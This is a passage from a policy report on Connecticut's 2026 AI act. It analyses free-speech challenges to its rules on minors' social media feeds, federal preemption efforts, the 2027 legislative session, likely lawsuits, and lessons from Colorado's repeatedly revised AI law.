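It is harder to say who could win, because a plaintiff must have lost money or property. The clearest case would involve the rule on prices. If a platform charged families $5 a month for a version without personalized recommendations and gave everyone else the ordinary version for free, each family could show exactly how much it had lost. The parent who paid could probably sue without having an account because, according to Wiggin and Dana, a 1979 amendment to CUTPA removed the need for a direct business relationship.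 A class action could combine many small claims.

A teenager would find it harder to sue over things she bought after seeing them in a feed that should have been closed. She would have to show that the violation caused the loss and that she wouldn't have bought them anyway.

### Free-speech objections and the courts

Technology companies and civil liberties groups have challenged similar laws in other states under the First Amendment. Courts have accepted limits on feeds more readily than they have accepted mandatory warnings.

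#### Whether a feed is the platform's speech

The companies mainly argue that choosing posts for a user is expression, much as choosing articles is for a newspaper. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated platforms' content moderation as expressive. The Court did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to what users do online.

Judge Edward Davila considered that question in August 2026, when Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked him to block the feed rules in California's Senate Bill 976. Those rules closely resemble Connecticut's. They require a parent's consent before a platform shows a known minor a personalized feed, and they set a default limit of one hour a day. The companies said their feeds convey a message, roughly that the user will find these posts interesting.

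Davila refused, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). He reasoned that the algorithms predict how likely a user is to like a post, comment on it or watch it to the end, and combine these predictions into a score. Someone sees a series of cat videos because of those predictions, not because the company's leaders think cats are good. He called the feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He considered moderation different because people at the company write standards about what is acceptable, such as a ban on hate speech, and those standards express a moral judgment.

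Supporters of the law make a similar argument. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that filed a brief on California's side, calls adding features that maximize engagement a "content-agnostic" choice that was profitable for companies and bad for users.

The reasoning would help Connecticut, because section 39 also restricts the use of information about the user and expressly leaves platforms free to remove posts they find objectionable. But it can be disputed, because a magazine that prints whatever its readers enjoy most still has an editorial policy, and the companies' engineers decide what their algorithms should aim for. Davila considered the engineers' role and didn't think it made the feeds expressive. His ruling is preliminary, and another court with different evidence could disagree.

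He later refused to block the rules during the companies' appeal, finding no irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). In September the companies asked a federal appeals court to block the rules during the appeal, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026).

In 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the region's appeals court, had already rejected NetChoice's request to block the feed rules. NetChoice is a trade group whose members include Meta and YouTube but not TikTok. EPIC, which supports the rules, describes the decision in *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025). The court also upheld California's requirement that minors' accounts be private by default, according to JURIST's *US federal court upholds California social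 media youth protection law*. The ruling on private accounts is encouraging for Connecticut's limit on contact with strangers.

#### The rights of users

Teenagers have free-speech rights of their own. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that California violates those rights by stopping teenagers from receiving recommended posts from other users (Mackey, 2026, *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*). A young artist with no followers, for instance, may rely on recommendations to reach others her age. This objection applies whether or not a feed expresses the company's views.

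The usual reply is that anyone can still find the posts by searching for them or following the people who wrote them. That is a good answer for teenagers who know what they are looking for, but a weaker one for those who don't. The companies also raised their users' rights in the California case, and Judge Davila still denied the injunction.

Another objection to age checks is that they burden adults. In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed age verification for pornographic websites, and Masnick and Gellis, in *Netchoice stories*, argue that such requirements are now spreading to lawful speech of every kind. They say a June 2026 Sixth Circuit ruling in favor of Ohio's restrictions on minors' use of social media relied on alarming anecdotes and ignored more complicated evidence. In October the Eleventh Circuit found Florida's restrictions likely constitutional, according to MediaPost's *Florida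 Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026). Connecticut's law limits this burden by letting adults keep the personalized feed if their age remains unclear after a check.

#### Warnings, time limits and published figures

The health warning is probably the part of section 39 most likely to be blocked in court. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that a court has already blocked Colorado's law on social media warnings. NetChoice is also challenging Minnesota's labels, arguing that they turn companies into "mouthpieces" for the state (Law360's *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*).

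States can answer that they have long required factual warnings on products such as cigarettes. Connecticut's wording is fairly careful, because it mentions possible benefits and attributes the warning to the Surgeon General. The warning's size and duration are harder to defend, because a platform could argue that a smaller notice, or one that users could close, would inform them just as well as a message that fills most of the screen for 30 seconds.

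Rules similar to other parts of the section have also had mixed results in court elsewhere. Davila's ruling in California did not block the state's one-hour default for personalized feeds, but a court blocked a comparable limit in Virginia. In 2024 Davila blocked California's restrictions on notifications at certain hours and its disclosure requirement, which resemble Connecticut's limits on notification hours and its requirement to disclose yearly figures.

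None of these rulings binds a federal court in Connecticut, which is in the Second Circuit. New York is in the same circuit, and NetChoice sued there on November 13, 2026, over a state law requiring warnings on social media. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, calls the warnings "state-scripted". If the Second Circuit rules on New York's warnings, its decision would bind federal trial judges in Connecticut.

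## What could change the dates still to come

A new state law, a federal law or a court order could still delay, change or block the duties that haven't begun. By early December 2026, only a state law had moved a date. It delayed the start of the verification pilot from July to October 2027 and also replaced the subscription rules. The rules on AI companions and the reporting channel at the largest AI developers were due to begin in less than four weeks, and there was no known bill or lawsuit to stop or delay them.

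### The 2027 legislative session

The Connecticut legislature's next regular session opens on January 6, 2027 and must end by June 9. The AI companion rules take effect five days before it opens, so legislators could postpone them only by holding a special session in December. During the regular session, they could still soften or suspend those rules. They could also still postpone the employment notices and the social media rules. This is the only regular session before either of those takes effect, because the next one opens in February 2028.

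Legislators could easily draft a delay to the employment notices, since they would only have to change the year in sections 8, 9 and 10. Even a bill with no stated effective date would take effect soon enough, because the default date would be October 1, 2027, the day the notices are due to begin. Legislators could also extend the cure period.

The senators who have spoken about 2027 want to add to the act. In Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Sens. Looney, Duff, and Maroney Praise Illinois Passage of Tough A.I. Law* (2026), the Senate's president, its majority leader and the sponsor of SB 5 call for "stricter public safety requirements for AI developers". They did so on July 8, the day after the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring developers to assess how likely their products are to cause mass casualties or serious property damage. They also name New York and California as models.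 Connecticut's section 2 protects employees who report such dangers but doesn't require a company to look for them, so a law like that of Illinois would fill a gap. The three senators didn't mention delaying or weakening any duty in the act.

Majority Leader Bob Duff also wants to pause new data centers. In September, Duff (2026), in *No new data centers in New England until we write the rules*, called for a halt to new data centers on the region's electricity grid until there are "strict laws on AI and data centers". By October he was proposing a statewide pause, although Connecticut has no large AI data centers, according to Martinez (2026), in *Connecticut mulls over statewide moratorium on AI data centers*. The pause would give lawmakers time to study the effects on electricity, water, infrastructure costs and noise, and Duff expects to work out the details in the 2027 session, according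 to WLAD's *Connecticut Senator Proposes Statewide Pause on Data Centers*. The proposal wouldn't change any of the act's dates. But Duff has tied data centers to stricter AI laws, so legislators may negotiate over both at once, which could give opponents of the employment notices something to bargain with.

Business groups are most likely to ask for what they failed to get in 2026, such as the small-business exemption that CBIA wanted. The first employment notices are due less than four months after the session ends. A small employer that buys its hiring software has a reasonable case for more time, particularly if the developer is slow to supply the information. But employers' case for more time is weaker than it was in 2026, because they have had a year to prepare since the act passed.

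The AI working group, in which business has half the votes, must report by February 1, early enough for committees to turn its recommendations into bills. Most of its assignments concern new rules, such as legislation on general-purpose AI models, so its report is more likely to expand the act than to change its dates, though the group could also recommend a delay.

### Federal preemption

A valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, which lawyers call preemption. By the end of November 2026, Congress hadn't passed a law overriding state AI laws in general. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts at preemption in the previous year as an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement.

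#### The executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast, it told the US attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. States whose AI laws count as "onerous" also lose access to some funding from a federal broadband program. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. That seems right, and the order itself doesn't cancel any. The task force has to persuade a court that a state law is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law.

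The order didn't stop states from legislating. Six months later, they were increasingly regulating AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026). Connecticut approved its act during those six months.

The order concerns state AI laws in general, including Connecticut's act. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of onerous laws, including any that force AI companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. A list published on time could not have included Connecticut's act, which was still a bill in March 2026. If officials look at the act now, they might object to its many required notices.

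The order bars officials drafting a proposed federal law from recommending that it override state protections for children or state rules on government purchases of AI. This limit does not apply to the task force, which could in principle challenge section 6, on minors who use AI companions. But a suit against rules that stop chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves would be hard to defend politically.

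In August 2026, the Justice Department supported a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)). The department filed a statement of interest, which gives the federal government's views in someone else's case.

#### The Federal Trade Commission

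On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement about the accuracy of AI. According to the draft, a law like Colorado's 2024 AI act is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Under implied preemption, a conflict with federal law can override a state law even if Congress never said so. Colorado had already repealed its 2024 act (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

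EPIC replied that the FTC cannot preempt state law. A policy statement doesn't bind courts, but companies could cite it when they challenge a state law. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

The FTC's argument doesn't fit Connecticut's act well. Colorado's old law would have required companies to take care to prevent discriminatory results, and the FTC could argue that this pushes them to alter accurate outputs. Connecticut's sections 9 and 10 require employers to give notices but don't require them to change outputs. Sections 13 and 14, on discrimination complaints, fit the argument better because they give employers a reason to test software for bias and adjust it. But they mainly apply an old rule to new software, and they have been in force since October 2026.

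#### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed overriding state AI laws to different degrees. In June 2026, a bipartisan pair of House members released a draft that would have stopped states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

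The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is narrower. It would bar "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: transparency about risks, third-party auditing and incident reporting. It would not affect generally applicable law, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for minors, or state procurement. If it passed, most of Connecticut's remaining duties would probably still take effect.

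| Duty in Connecticut | Start | Likely effect of the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous channel at large frontier developers | January 1, 2027 | Unclear: a court might treat internal reports as incident reporting |
| AI companions: rules for minors | January 1, 2027 | None, because the bill leaves protections for minors alone |
| AI companions: rules for all users | January 1, 2027 | Probably none, but less certain if the operator also developed the model |
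| Verification pilot | October 1, 2027 | Probably none, because companies don't have to take part |
| Employers' notices about hiring software | October 1, 2027 | None, because they are rules for users of AI |
| Developers' duty to give employers information | October 1, 2027 | Probably none: the information concerns personal data and how the software works, not catastrophic risks |
| Social media and minors | January 1, 2028 | None, because the rules protect minors |

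The word "new" could also protect the anonymous channel. Connecticut enacted that duty in May 2026, so the state could argue that it isn't new, even though the deadline is in 2027. The senators' proposal for 2027 wouldn't have that protection. It would make developers assess and disclose catastrophic risks, which is the kind of state law the bill would prevent, so the bill threatens the planned additions more than the existing act.

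Even that threat may be receding. On November 19, Trahan published an explanation of the bill that calls for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only state laws that are less protective. Someone would still have to decide which laws those are, and a whistleblower rule is hard to compare with an auditing rule.

Democrats will control the House from January 2027. Bills that Congress hasn't passed by then will expire, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Congress could still pass something before October 2027, but none of these proposals seems likely to stop the employment notices or the social media rules from starting on time.

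### Lawsuits

No lawsuit against Connecticut's act was known by early December 2026. Section 39, on social media and minors, is the most likely target because NetChoice has sued over similar laws elsewhere and had more than a year left to sue over this one.

NetChoice often sues shortly before a law begins. It sued Vermont over the state's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act only weeks before that law's start in early 2027, as *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law* (Sugue, 2026) reported on November 27. If it follows that pattern in Connecticut, it would sue in late 2027, too late for the legislature to rewrite section 39 in its regular session.

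Connecticut can probably expect arguments like those in the Vermont case. Vermont requires "proportionate" methods of estimating age. NetChoice objects that the law doesn't define this standard or protect a company that picks one method over another, and that websites will have to collect sensitive information from adults as well as minors. Connecticut's standard, "commercially reasonable and technically feasible" methods, is also open to the complaint that it is vague. The complaint about sensitive information is weaker in Connecticut, because platforms must immediately delete what they collect for an age check and may presume that a user is an adult if the check is inconclusive.

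NetChoice has also sued to block New York's SAFE for Kids Act (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*). New York, Vermont and Connecticut are all in the Second Circuit, so an appeals ruling in the New York or Vermont case could settle much of the law on section 39 before anyone sues over it, although appeals may not finish by January 2028.

If a company or trade group sues, it will probably ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the state from enforcing a rule while the case continues. The judge could block part of section 39, such as the health warning, and let the rest take effect. Since the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Trump v. CASA*, a preliminary injunction generally protects only the parties to the case. If NetChoice won such an order, its members could ignore the blocked rule while the order lasted, but a small forum that isn't a member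 would still have to follow the rule.

If section 39 allows private suits, as its wording suggests, an injunction against the Attorney General also wouldn't stop a family from suing under CUTPA. The platform would have to raise its free-speech defense in that suit too.

AI companies could challenge other parts of the act. xAI has already sued the state in both Colorado and Minnesota. The companion rules limit what a chatbot may say and require it to make certain statements, so they raise their own free-speech questions. A company that wanted to block these rules before January 1, 2027 would have to sue almost immediately.

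### What happened in Colorado

Colorado changed its AI law twice before anyone had to follow it. Governor Jared Polis signed the original, Senate Bill 24-205, on May 17, 2024, and urged legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. It covered AI used in important decisions about things like jobs, loans and housing. It would have required both the developers of these systems and the businesses using them to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", and required the businesses to assess each system's impact.

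Colorado legislators tried and failed to amend their state's AI law in their 2025 session. In a special session that August, they postponed it to June 30, 2026. xAI and the Justice Department challenged the law in court, but the legislature passed a replacement before any judge ruled. Governor Polis signed the replacement, which relies mainly on notices, on May 14, 2026, 47 days before the original law was due to start. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The new law starts on January 1, 2027, more than two and a half years after Polis signed the original.

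The original law had a lead time of about twenty months. In Connecticut, social media platforms have nineteen months and employers have sixteen. A long wait gives businesses time to prepare and opponents time to lobby, sue and wait for a friendlier government in Washington. Postponing a duty that hasn't started does little visible harm, since nobody has yet benefited from it. Something similar happened on a smaller scale with Connecticut's subscription rule, which the legislature narrowed four months before it was due to begin.

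Colorado replaced its law for reasons besides the waiting period. The governor had doubts from the beginning, and companies objected more to the duty of care and the impact assessments than to the date. Connecticut's Senate removed the most contested employment duties before it passed SB 5, and the remaining notices resemble the part of Colorado's law that survived. Colorado's replacement is stricter in some ways, since it lets people ask for human review. Colorado's history is therefore better evidence that Connecticut might postpone the notices than that it will abolish them.

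Connecticut also has duties already in force. Colorado's original law was a single scheme, so a delay stopped all of it. A Connecticut legislator who wants to postpone the employment notices has to do so separately, while the rules on subscriptions, whistleblowers, AI-generated media, discrimination complaints and layoffs continue. The Connecticut Attorney General has told consumers that they have had new rights since October 1, and large AI companies have already had to change their products and contracts. Repealing those rules would take away rights people already have and save the companies less than it would have before they complied.

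That protection doesn't extend to the later duties, which nobody has had to follow yet. Employers have invested little in notices that aren't due until October 2027, and may still prefer a delay. Colorado's new law could influence whether Connecticut legislators grant one. It will have been in force for about five months when their session ends on June 9, long enough for them to see whether Colorado employers can manage the notices.
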